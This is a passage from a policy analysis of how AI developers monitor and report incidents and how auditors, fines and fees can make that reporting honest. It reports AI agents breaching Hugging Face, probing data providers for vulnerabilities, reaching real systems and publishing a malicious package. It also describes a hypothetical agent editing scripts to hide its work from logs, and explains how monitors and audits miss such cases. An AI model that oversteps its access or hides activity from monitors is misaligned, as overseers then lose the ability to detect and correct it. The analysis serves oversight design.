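The report is therefore missing because the law is narrow, not because a company exploited its discretion. OpenAI arguably had no duty to publish an account of the breach, but it did so five days after Hugging Face's announcement, well within the 15 days that California allows after discovery. The public also probably learned more from that account than officials would have learned from SB 53's short form.

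But this was an easy case for disclosure. The victim had already announced the attack and attributed it to an AI agent, so outsiders were likely to trace it to OpenAI (q in the reporting rule was close to 1). Even a company that cared only about its own losses would have expected to lose more by staying silent. The episode is much weaker evidence of how a developer would act if its agents deceived it inside the company and no outsider noticed.

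The duty to report would probably have been clearer under the EU's code of practice or the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, because neither makes such a report depend on an injury. New York and Illinois use the same categories as California, so a similar breach in January 2027 would raise the same doubts there.

Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with conditions like these. Officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but the law requires one only if the company has already concluded that it did. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event was unexpected, indicated advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safeguards. The Hugging Face breach would easily meet all three criteria, whatever the agents intended.

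### What the monitors covered

A count of reports is hard to interpret unless we know how much activity the company monitored. Suppose one developer monitors 60% of its agents' sessions and finds six incidents, while another monitors 10% and finds two. If the monitored sessions were typical and the monitors equally good, the first developer had about 10 incidents in all and the second about 20, even though the first found three times as many.

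OpenAI's published description of its ChatGPT monitoring lacks the figures needed for such a comparison. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated tools flag accounts and conversations, trained staff assess them in context, and a limited subset receives a deeper investigation. It doesn't state what share of conversations the tools analyze or how many cases pass each stage. The 200 referrals are the cases left after this process, and outsiders can't tell how many serious cases were dropped at earlier stages.

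OpenAI's monitoring missed at least one important case. Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return didn't detect it, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. On that account, ChatGPT gave advice on how to avoid being flagged again, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI therefore had another opportunity to act after deciding in June 2025 not to call the police, but didn't know it. O'Leary promised in a letter that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat offenders and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

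The companies' monitoring of their own agents is even harder to assess. The agents in the Hugging Face breach exchanged more than 70,000 messages over five days, according to research that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed how and when OpenAI detected the breach as an open question. If an alert arrived on the first day, the weakness was slow review. If none arrived, the monitor either didn't cover the activity or had too high a threshold.

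An independent laboratory also found that, as early as March 2026, agents given ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for vulnerabilities when normal retrieval failed. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models, told that they had no internet access, reached real systems during hacking exercises. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. These disclosures don't include the total number of sessions, so they can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen.

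The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did publish a total. In late July it tested agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access deliberately switched on, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8% of runs). The test was demanding, so ordinary use may be much safer. Still, the figure is usable because the institute counted what happened in a known number of runs. A developer could publish the same kind of figure for its internal agents.

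Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record of incidents is "selected by disclosure". A developer that monitors widely and publishes what it finds will add more incidents to such a record than one that rarely looks. There is no evidence in these cases that an AI company deliberately left activity unmonitored to save money, as TD Bank did. But when a developer reports few incidents, the public can't yet tell whether few occurred or the developer monitored too little to find them.

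### Amazon's million reports

The clearest case of over-reporting comes from an older duty. American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Suspicion is enough to trigger this duty, so it is closer to an alert duty than the new AI laws are.

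The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 1.5 million of them had some connection to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that more than two-thirds of the AI-related reports came from one company's scans of training data.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, from training data | 1.1 million |
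| Other companies, from training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images with uploads and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other AI-related exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear from the report | More than 133,000 |

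Amazon made about 99% of the reports from training data. The company had scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. Its software compared the files' digital fingerprints, called hashes, with those of known abuse images. Such software can accept approximate matches, and the looser the match, the more innocent files it flags. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026).

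After people reviewed the matches, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports as abuse material and retracted the rest. That is a precision of 0.4%, close to that of the invented company facing a $1 billion loss. The monitor didn't have to be especially inaccurate to produce this result, because real abuse images were so rare. If Amazon scanned five billion files, it wrongly flagged only about one in 4,600, yet it still made 250 false reports for every true one.

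NCMEC could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports, whether or not they were accurate. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes NCMEC's reply to a Stanford researcher, which said the reports didn't include the file, its hash, or where on the web Amazon had found it. Investigators therefore couldn't look for an offender or a victim, and NCMEC couldn't ask a website to remove the image. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that other companies sent very few AI-related reports, and that those included details the police could use.

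Amazon said it did not have the information and had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But it later gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images and promised to include usable information in future reports where available, so at least some of the missing details were recoverable.

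Amazon could also have checked the matches before reporting them. At 10 seconds per file, one person could review all 1.1 million in about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of work. Videos would take longer, and the work can be distressing, but the cost would have been small for a company of Amazon's size. Automated reports cost almost nothing. If each costs $1 and the company expects to lose $1,000 by withholding a genuine one, under the reporting rule it would send any match with more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

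Amazon's reporting looks defensive, with some carelessness about what happened to the reports afterward. Amazon had no obvious serious report to hide among the others, because the images came from other people's websites. It also had little to gain from sending so many reports, which made its AI products appear to be a major source of abuse images. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026, and a company that knew its threshold was over-inclusive could easily have mentioned this much earlier. Still, poor communication explains the delay at least as well as a wish to hide something, and no known internal messages suggest dumping.

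The wasted reports were also misleading. Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and none of its reports involved an AI-generated image. But NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used for anything from an AI-made picture to an old photograph found in training data. The New York Times reported the total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. As Pfefferkorn points out, members of Congress were therefore considering legislation with a badly mistaken idea of the problem.

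The annual totals were also misleading. According to NCMEC, AI-related reports rose more than 22-fold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's training-data reports, the 2025 total would be about 400,000, still around six times the 2024 figure. More than 133,000 of those remaining reports didn't explain what role AI had played. Amazon was the extreme case, but NCMEC also named Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where an offense had occurred.

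Amazon AI Services filed under its own name, so NCMEC knew which company to contact. Staff could also separate its reports from the rest, which probably limited the harm to other cases. Even so, the problem lasted through 2025, although Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which gave the two organizations ample opportunity to talk. Knowing who sent the reports evidently isn't enough to solve the problem if the recipient can't see how the sender set its reporting threshold.

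Reporting improved after the problem became public. NCMEC noted significantly better reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI in early 2026, and Amazon says it has substantially reduced its false positive rate. NCMEC's full count for 2026, including reports from training data, is probably months away.

Better monitors could reduce the number of weak reports without missing more real abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced an image classifier developed with NCMEC. In early testing it flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. That nearly doubles the share of flagged images that are actually abusive. If Amazon's 2025 reports had improved by the same proportion, there would still have been about 130 false reports for every true one. A company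 with a threshold that loose would also have to tighten it or have people check the matches before reporting them.

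## Can an audit tell a badly tuned monitor from a safe system?

Suppose two companies each handle a million sessions a month and each send officials 12 reports. The riskier company is the one from the earlier example with an alarm threshold of 4.4. It has 100 serious sessions a month, of which it reports eight and misses 92. The safer company has 10 serious sessions a month and a threshold of 4.25. It reports one and misses nine.

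Officials can't tell the two companies apart by counting reports. If they look at the quality of the reports, they may even prefer the riskier company, because eight of its 12 reports are serious, while only one of the safer company's is.

Auditors have to examine what the companies didn't report. They can read cases just under the threshold, plant known cases, run stored logs through a second monitor, or study how the threshold has changed.

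### Reading cases just under the threshold

If an auditor draws 100 of the riskier company's unreported sessions at random, the sample has less than a 1% chance of containing even one serious session, because only 92 of nearly a million are serious. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to draw about 32,600 sessions. At two hours each, one person would need more than 30 years to read them.

A below-threshold test samples the unreported sessions most likely to be serious. Between scores of 3 and 4.4, the riskier company has about 1,390 unreported sessions, of which 42 are serious. A random sample of 100 of these sessions contains three serious ones on average, and at least one about 96% of the time. Reading the sample takes one person 200 hours, or five weeks.

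At the safer company, only about four of the 1,340 sessions that scored between 3 and the threshold are serious, so a sample of 100 includes at least one 26% of the time. The auditor would find two or more serious sessions about 82% of the time at the riskier company and 3% at the safer one. The test can therefore usually distinguish companies that send the same number of reports.

The audit gives only a rough idea of how many cases a company missed. If three of the 100 sampled sessions are serious, the true number of serious sessions in the 3 to 4.4 range could plausibly be as low as 9 or as high as 118.

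The test also can't find serious sessions that the monitor scored low. Of the riskier company's 92 missed sessions, 50 scored below 3, mixed in with almost a million harmless ones. The problem is worse if the monitor can't detect a whole kind of behavior. If the company never trained it on sessions where agents edit scripts to stop their work from being logged, those sessions would score like harmless ones, and only about one in 740 would reach 3. A below-threshold test would find almost nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

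### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, the auditor places known serious cases among the real sessions and counts how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29, the auditor can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such cases, because a monitor with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.9^29 is about 0.047). If the monitor misses one case, the auditor needs 46 cases to support the same conclusion. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 cases without a miss.

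But 90% would be a bad pass mark for the company in the example, because its monitor catches only 46% of serious sessions even at 3.1, the best threshold for the public. The auditor would learn more from the detection rate itself. Given 29 typical cases, the monitor would catch about 13 at a threshold of 3.1 and about two at 4.4, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

The auditor can also use the detection rate to estimate how many serious sessions there are. If the monitor catches 8% of seeded cases and the company has confirmed eight real ones, the true total is probably around 100. A precise estimate needs a larger test, since catching two of 29 seeded cases is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 23%. Catching 24 of 300 would narrow the range to between 5% and 12%, and the estimated total to between about 70 and 150. Allowing for chance in the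 number of real cases found would widen the range for the total.

These calculations assume the seeded cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose the auditor writes obvious cases that score 6 on average instead of 3. The riskier company, with its threshold at 4.4, would catch about 27 of the 29 seeded cases, even though it catches only 8% of real serious sessions. Cases adapted from real incidents, including ones that monitors missed, would give a more realistic result.

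A company might also recognize the seeded cases. If the riskier company recognized half of them and flagged all of those, its measured detection rate would be 54%, higher than that of an honest company with the best threshold. AI developers may be unusually good at recognizing seeded cases, because they could train a model to spot artificial transcripts. Auditors can make the cases harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts, choosing random dates and telling as few employees as possible. They can also check afterward whether the seeded cases received higher scores or faster reviews than similar real ones.

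The test can also reveal unmonitored activity if the auditor spreads the cases across everything the company does. A company that monitors 60% of its agents' sessions can't catch much more than 60% of the cases, however good its monitor is.

Seeded tests are less useful for checking the last step, in which lawyers decide whether to report. The state laws exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a company that learned a case was planted would have no duty to report it. The auditor could still follow the case from the monitor to the analyst to the lawyers, and reveal that it was planted just before the company filed.

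### Running stored logs through a second monitor

An auditor can also run the company's stored logs through an independent monitor to find serious sessions that the company's monitor scored low. This doesn't require anyone to invent realistic cases.

Comparing the two monitors gives an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For serious sessions, the formula is:

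estimated total = (found by company × found by auditor) / found by both

Suppose the auditor's monitor is as accurate as the riskier company's but makes independent mistakes. With its threshold at 3.1, it finds 46 serious sessions, including about four of the company's eight. The estimated total is 8 × 46/4, or 92, close to the true total of 100.

In practice the two monitors' mistakes probably won't be independent. If both learned from the same examples, they will tend to catch and miss the same sessions. If the auditor's monitor found seven of the company's eight, the estimate would fall to 53. The auditor should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum, and use a monitor built by different people from different data.

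The method also takes a lot of labor, because people have to confirm the alerts. At 3.1, the second monitor raises about 1,010 alerts, which would take one reviewer about a year to confirm at two hours each.

An audit of the logs can't find activity that was never logged. A second monitor would also miss the hour of work that the coding agent kept out of the logs, though it could catch the script edit that stopped the logging if that edit was logged. Auditors could look for gaps by comparing the logs with other records, such as the computing time each agent used.

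### Studying the history of the threshold

Reading the change history of the monitor's alert threshold takes the least work of any check, and the auditor doesn't have to see user data. The record should show who approved each change and why, and the auditor can compare the dates of the changes with daily alert counts and events such as inspections. This check gives better evidence of motive than the others, but it can't show how many cases the monitor missed.

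A record of threshold changes would not reveal that a company chose a bad threshold at the start and never changed it. A company could also make the monitor less sensitive without changing the threshold. If engineers retrain the monitor and every score falls by 1.3, a threshold of 3.1 has the same effect as 4.4 did before. To detect this, the auditor can keep a fixed set of old sessions and have the company rescore them after each update. In this example, a session that used to score 3.1 would now score 1.8.

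### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these checks depend on auditors reporting what they find, which they may be reluctant to do if the company they audit can replace them. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

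Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a reformed system, which changed four things:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work;
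- independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a few weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeated ones earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

To learn how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had engineering colleges repeat readings at plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported about 84% of readings at these plants as within legal limits, but only 56% of the repeated readings were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For particulate pollution from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

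The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one. So the improvement came at least partly from the new incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeated readings.

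The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations and the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Accurate readings posed the greatest risk to those plants because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants studied.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. Repeating readings, for example, might achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. A government that adopted only the cheapest part for AI audits shouldn't expect the same result.

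Two differences also make the reforms harder to copy. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and expect a similar number, but two experts may disagree about whether an agent was hiding something. The closest equivalent to remeasuring would be to have a second team classify some of the same sessions without seeing the auditor's conclusions. Random assignment works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year, but if only three firms could audit a frontier developer, the developer would soon know all of them.

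### What inspections did to Italian banks

Gujarat's plants changed their emissions under scrutiny, but for a reporting duty it also matters whether scrutiny changes what companies report. Gara and colleagues used 2012 and 2013 data on 736 Italian banks, 325 of which inspectors visited. In their preferred comparison, an inspection increased a bank's reports of suspicious transactions by about 18%. The probability that a bank filed any report in a given quarter rose by about eight percentage points.

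The Italian authority gives each report its own risk rating. On average, an inspected bank filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports and 1.7 more high-rated ones a quarter, so the share of high-rated reports stayed roughly the same. That share would have fallen if the banks had been filing needless reports to protect themselves.

The banks' own ratings improved more than the authority's. After an inspection, the share of reports that banks themselves labeled high-risk rose by about seven percentage points. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have been trying harder to find risky transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they were. An AI developer might similarly raise its severity ratings after a bad audit, so officials should rate at least a sample of reports themselves.

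Inspections had a statistically clear effect on the total number of reports only where inspectors followed up with some action, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. This may be because inspectors took action where the problems were worst and the banks had the most room to improve. Inspectors also didn't choose banks at random. The researchers compared each inspected bank with similar uninspected ones, but they can't rule out that the two groups differed in some other way.

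### What auditors of AI developers can examine

No American state yet requires an outside audit of an AI developer's monitors. California's SB 53 contains no audit requirement, and New York dropped the one in its original RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that California will therefore have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations. These sources are unlikely to reveal that a monitor's threshold was set too high, for example at 4.4 instead of 3.1.

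The Illinois audits will begin in 2028, and lawyers disagree, at least implicitly, about whether they will cover incident reporting. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole act, but the Illinois General Assembly's text limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency. However, the act would accept a federal law as a substitute only if that law also required audits of incident reporting, so legislators may have intended a broader audit.

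Even under the narrow reading, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and check whether it has kept its framework's commitments on identifying incidents. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to review 100 sessions just under its threshold every month, but can check little if the developer promised only appropriate monitoring. Developers that want an easy audit therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes existing frameworks for this vagueness, citing one that commits a company only to the possibility of seeking outside advice.

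Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That could include monitor scores and logs, though the act doesn't mention them. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits would barely affect a review of the threshold's history, but they could prevent an auditor from running logs through a second monitor unless the developer allowed that software on its computers. The developer must publish the auditor's report and send it to state officials within 30 days, but it may redact trade secrets and security details from both copies.

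The developer will also choose and pay the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. Illinois prohibits any financial interest between the two companies and payments that depend on the audit's result. It doesn't assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund or have anyone repeat their work. An auditor could follow every rule and still know that it might lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

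California has started to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. An auditing firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. Organizations that meet additional standards can apply for a state credential. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to move some of the deadlines up by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies.

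An auditor based at the company could plant test cases and watch the monitor's thresholds throughout the year, which would make it harder for the company to prepare for a visit. But someone who worked beside the same engineers every day might become reluctant to criticize them.

A bipartisan draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license organizations to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

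### How much assurance a current audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It recommends that auditors examine a company's practices as a whole, including internal uses of its models, instead of testing only the products it sells. This matters for monitors because a test of a finished model can't show who watches the company's own agents or what happens to an alert. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from more auditing.

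The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second level, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A clean audit today can therefore increase confidence that a company made no honest mistake in tuning its monitors, but it can't rule out that the company deliberately misled the auditor.

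Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make some of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A company could, for example, raise its monitor's threshold the day after an audit. They propose adding continuous automated checks, and reviews after major changes or incidents. The auditor could receive an automatic notice whenever the monitor's threshold changed or its scores on the fixed set of old sessions shifted.

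### Too few auditors, and too many private conversations

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, similarly argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The center replies that companies have until 2028 to prepare and that the requirement will create demand for auditors.

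That demand could attract good auditors or merely cheap ones, and many audits in Gujarat sold for less than the cost of the measurements they were supposed to contain. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could also repeat a random sample of audits, as the engineering colleges did. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the four checks on monitors would need perhaps a few dozen people who understand both statistics and AI systems, but the developers would be competing to hire the same people.

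Privacy is a stronger objection to some of the checks. Of the 100 sessions in the below-threshold test at the riskier company, about 97 would be harmless, and many could contain medical questions or other private matters. Running all the logs through a second monitor would expose a million sessions to new software, though people would read only the thousand or so that it flagged.

Auditors can reduce the intrusion by working on the company's computers, removing names, and reading a full conversation only when a summary isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. But a summary can leave out the detail that makes a session serious, and if the developer's model writes it, the auditor is trusting the company again. Seeded tests and the threshold's history avoid most of the problem, so an auditor could start with those and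 read users' conversations only if the results looked bad.

The objection is much weaker for the developer's own agents. Their logs contain mostly company code and messages between machines, so the main concern is trade secrets, which Illinois already lets developers protect. Outsiders are also least likely to notice when an agent deceives its developer inside the company, so an audit would add the most here to what officials can learn in other ways.

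## What penalties, fees and limits bring out truthful reports?

A good audit makes officials more likely to discover an unreported case, and the penalty determines how much that worries the company. Raising the fine for silence can therefore lead to more reports. In the earlier example, a larger loss helped up to about $33 million, beyond which officials received more reports than they could read. A larger fine can also reduce reporting, because a company that pays heavily for what it finds may look less hard.

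### How much a confession can cost

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that an offender will report its own violation only if the sanction after reporting is no more than the expected sanction for silence, which is the full sanction multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a 5% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, silence costs $50,000 on average, so a company will confess only if confessing costs $50,000 or less. If analysts and lawyers cost $20,000, everything else that might follow, including investigations and bad publicity, can cost at most $30,000.

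In the model, cutting a $1 million fine to $50,000 for companies that confess doesn't weaken deterrence. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a company expects to lose $50,000 per violation whether it confesses or stays silent, so it has as much reason as before to prevent violations. Officials also save the cost of investigating companies that confess. This theoretical result assumes that a company knows it has committed a violation and can estimate the chance of discovery, but an AI developer may know neither.

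Fines that grow by the day, as in both federal bills, give a company a strong reason to report on time, but once it has missed the deadline by a few weeks, it may save money by never reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that reports after 30 days of silence could owe up to $30 million. If it instead stays silent for a year with a 5% chance of discovery, its expected fine is at most about $18 million. Courts could avoid this problem by fining companies that come forward late far less than companies that officials catch.

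### When liability discourages monitoring

A developer often learns about an incident only through its own monitoring, which it can choose not to do. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) restates Arlen's 1994 argument that monitoring can reduce a company's violations but also makes the authorities more likely to learn about those that remain. If the second effect is larger, a company that pays for every violation is better off not monitoring.

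For example, a developer that doesn't monitor its agents might have 10 incidents a year. Outsiders discover 5% of them, and each discovery costs the company $10 million, so it expects to lose $5 million a year. Monitoring would let engineers stop some problems early, leaving six incidents, but the logs and alerts would raise the chance of discovery to 50%, and the expected loss would rise to $30 million. The company therefore saves $25 million a year by not monitoring, plus the cost of the monitor, and doubling the penalty would raise the $25 million to $50 million.

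Legislators could set a separate penalty for failing to monitor. In this example, monitoring would be cheaper if that penalty exceeded $25 million a year plus the cost of the monitor. Legislators could instead reduce the penalty per incident for companies that monitor. It would have to fall from $10 million to less than $1.7 million.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend high default penalties that fall sharply if a company monitored, investigated and reported, though it would still pay something for every violation. The remaining liability matters because courts can't specify every useful precaution. A judge could check whether a developer ran a monitor, but would struggle to decide how much access its agents should have had. A developer that pays for the resulting harm has a reason to use its own knowledge to choose the right level of access.

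A penalty for failing to investigate would also make a company's promises more believable. A developer may gain from promising a thorough investigation before an incident, but carrying it out afterward mostly hurts the developer, so employees and officials have reason to doubt the promise. Arlen and Kraakman argue that ordinary liability can't solve this problem, because it makes investigating more expensive without penalizing the company for breaking its promise. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, which helps if the framework contains a specific promise.

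But a penalty for failing to monitor would work only if officials could recognize poor monitoring. A company could satisfy a loosely worded duty with a monitor that almost never raises an alert, so audits would have to measure what the monitor misses.

The field evidence for penalty discounts is discouraging. In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission introduced lower fines for convicted companies that had effective compliance programs, reported themselves or cooperated with investigators. Arlen cites research showing that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the change as before, which suggests that the discounts did little to speed up detection. Arlen argues that the discounts were too small. The percentage reduction was smallest for large companies whose managers were involved in the crime, the cases in which investigators most need inside help.

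The length of a crime is an imperfect measure, though. Researchers can study only the crimes that authorities discover, and better monitoring could uncover old crimes as well as stop new ones sooner. Sentencing data are also ambiguous. On average, only about one convicted company a year had reported itself. This could mean that companies rarely report themselves, or that those that do avoid conviction. Arlen favors the second explanation, because the Department of Justice began encouraging prosecutors in 1999 not to charge companies that had policed themselves well.

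Penalties that could destroy a company may be especially counterproductive. Hamdani and Klement argue on theoretical grounds that very harsh penalties can discourage monitoring within professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction.

### Moderate fines and a fee for each report

Takáts's model addresses the opposite problem, in which a bank monitors its transfers but reports too many of them. Takáts shows that a fine produces useful reports only if it lies between two limits. It must be large enough to make the bank monitor, but not so large that the bank also reports transfers with low signals:

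minimum fine = (h × c + m)/(αδ × I0)

maximum fine = c/(β0 × I0)

Here h is the share of transfers with a high signal, m is the cost of monitoring one transfer, and c is the cost of a report. As before, αδ is the share of transfers that are laundering and have a high signal, β0 is the chance of laundering after a low signal, and I0 is the government's effort on unreported transfers.

In the earlier bank example, 18% of transfers had a high signal and a report cost $1,000. If monitoring costs $100 per transfer, the minimum fine is about $255,000 and the maximum about $6.7 million. That range is wide enough for legislators to make a large error in setting the fine and still get useful reports.

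Cheap reports can eliminate the range of workable fines. If software cuts the cost of a report to $10, the minimum fine falls to about $93,000 but the maximum falls to $67,000. Any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would then also make it report everything. Takáts proposes a fee for each report. A $4 fee would be just enough to reopen the range, and a $990 fee would restore the original one. Each weak report makes the others less useful, and the fee charges the bank for this harm, which it would otherwise ignore.

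In the earlier example, an AI developer sends 25,000 reports a month because each costs it only $200, while a missed case that is discovered costs it $10 million. A larger fee of about $5,900 per report would bring the developer back to 1,000 reports a month, the number officials can read. It would then pay about $5.9 million a month.

Takáts suggests returning the fees to the industry, since they are meant to change behavior, not raise revenue. Basing each company's refund on how many reports it sent would cancel the incentive. With only a few frontier developers, even equal refunds would weaken it. If five companies shared the money equally, each would get back a fifth of its own fees, and the fee would have to be 25% higher to have the same effect.

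A fee makes under-reporting worse. If a report costs a company $20,000 and an unreported case costs it $1 million when discovered, the same $5,900 fee would reduce the serious sessions it reports from eight a month to fewer than six. With a $30,000 fee, the company would report nothing, even when it was certain a session was serious.

Charging only for reports that officials judge to be weak would do less damage. A company facing a $30,000 charge for each weak report would report any session with more than a 62.5% chance of being serious. But officials would have to read reports to judge them, and an overloaded authority could read only a sample, so it would have to charge more for each weak report it found. The case for fees is theoretical, since the American data in Takáts's study come from a system without them.

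### Should fines fall as the harm rises?

Takáts recommends reducing fines for failing to report when the crime becomes more harmful, because investigators then search harder and are more likely to discover the failure. If the chance of discovery rises from 5% to 7.5%, a $1 million fine has to fall to about $667,000 to keep the expected fine at $50,000.

This reasoning depends on the reporter being an honest informant, as Takáts acknowledges. That is roughly true of a developer reporting on a customer, but not of one reporting on its own model, because a truthful report harms the company more when the incident is more serious.

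In the earlier example, reporting the minor incident costs the company $25,000 in total, so with a 5% chance of discovery the fine for not reporting it must be at least $500,000. Reporting the grave incident costs $120,000, so even if closer investigation raises the chance of discovery to 7.5%, the fine must be at least $1.6 million. For incidents that the developer may have caused, fines should therefore rise with the harm, unless the chance of discovery rises faster than the cost of reporting.

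Legislators could set separate penalties for causing an incident and for hiding it. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to prevent that damage, whatever the fine for hiding it. But having to pay damages also makes reporting an incident more expensive, so the fine for hiding one would still have to be large.

### Limiting the number of urgent reports

An authority could also limit over-reporting without charging a fee. For example, it could let each company mark only a fixed number of reports a month as urgent, so the company has to choose which ones to mark. If marks are free and unlimited, a company that fears blame may mark everything, and the marks become as uninformative as the reports from Takáts's bank.

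Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give the example of two people who vote on a series of proposals. Each cares strongly about some proposals and weakly about others. If they were asked about a single proposal, both would always claim to care strongly, because exaggerating has no downside. If they vote on two proposals and may claim to care strongly about only one, they do best to choose the one that matters more to them. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that such a limit makes people almost completely truthful when there are many independent decisions and the limit matches how often people really care strongly.

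For example, a company might have four reports, two of them serious. A quick response is worth $20,000 to the company for a serious report, because officials can help contain the damage, and $5,000 for a weak one. If the company can mark any number of reports for a quick response, it marks all four. If it can mark only two, it gains $40,000 by marking both serious reports and $25,000 by marking one of each, so it marks the serious ones.

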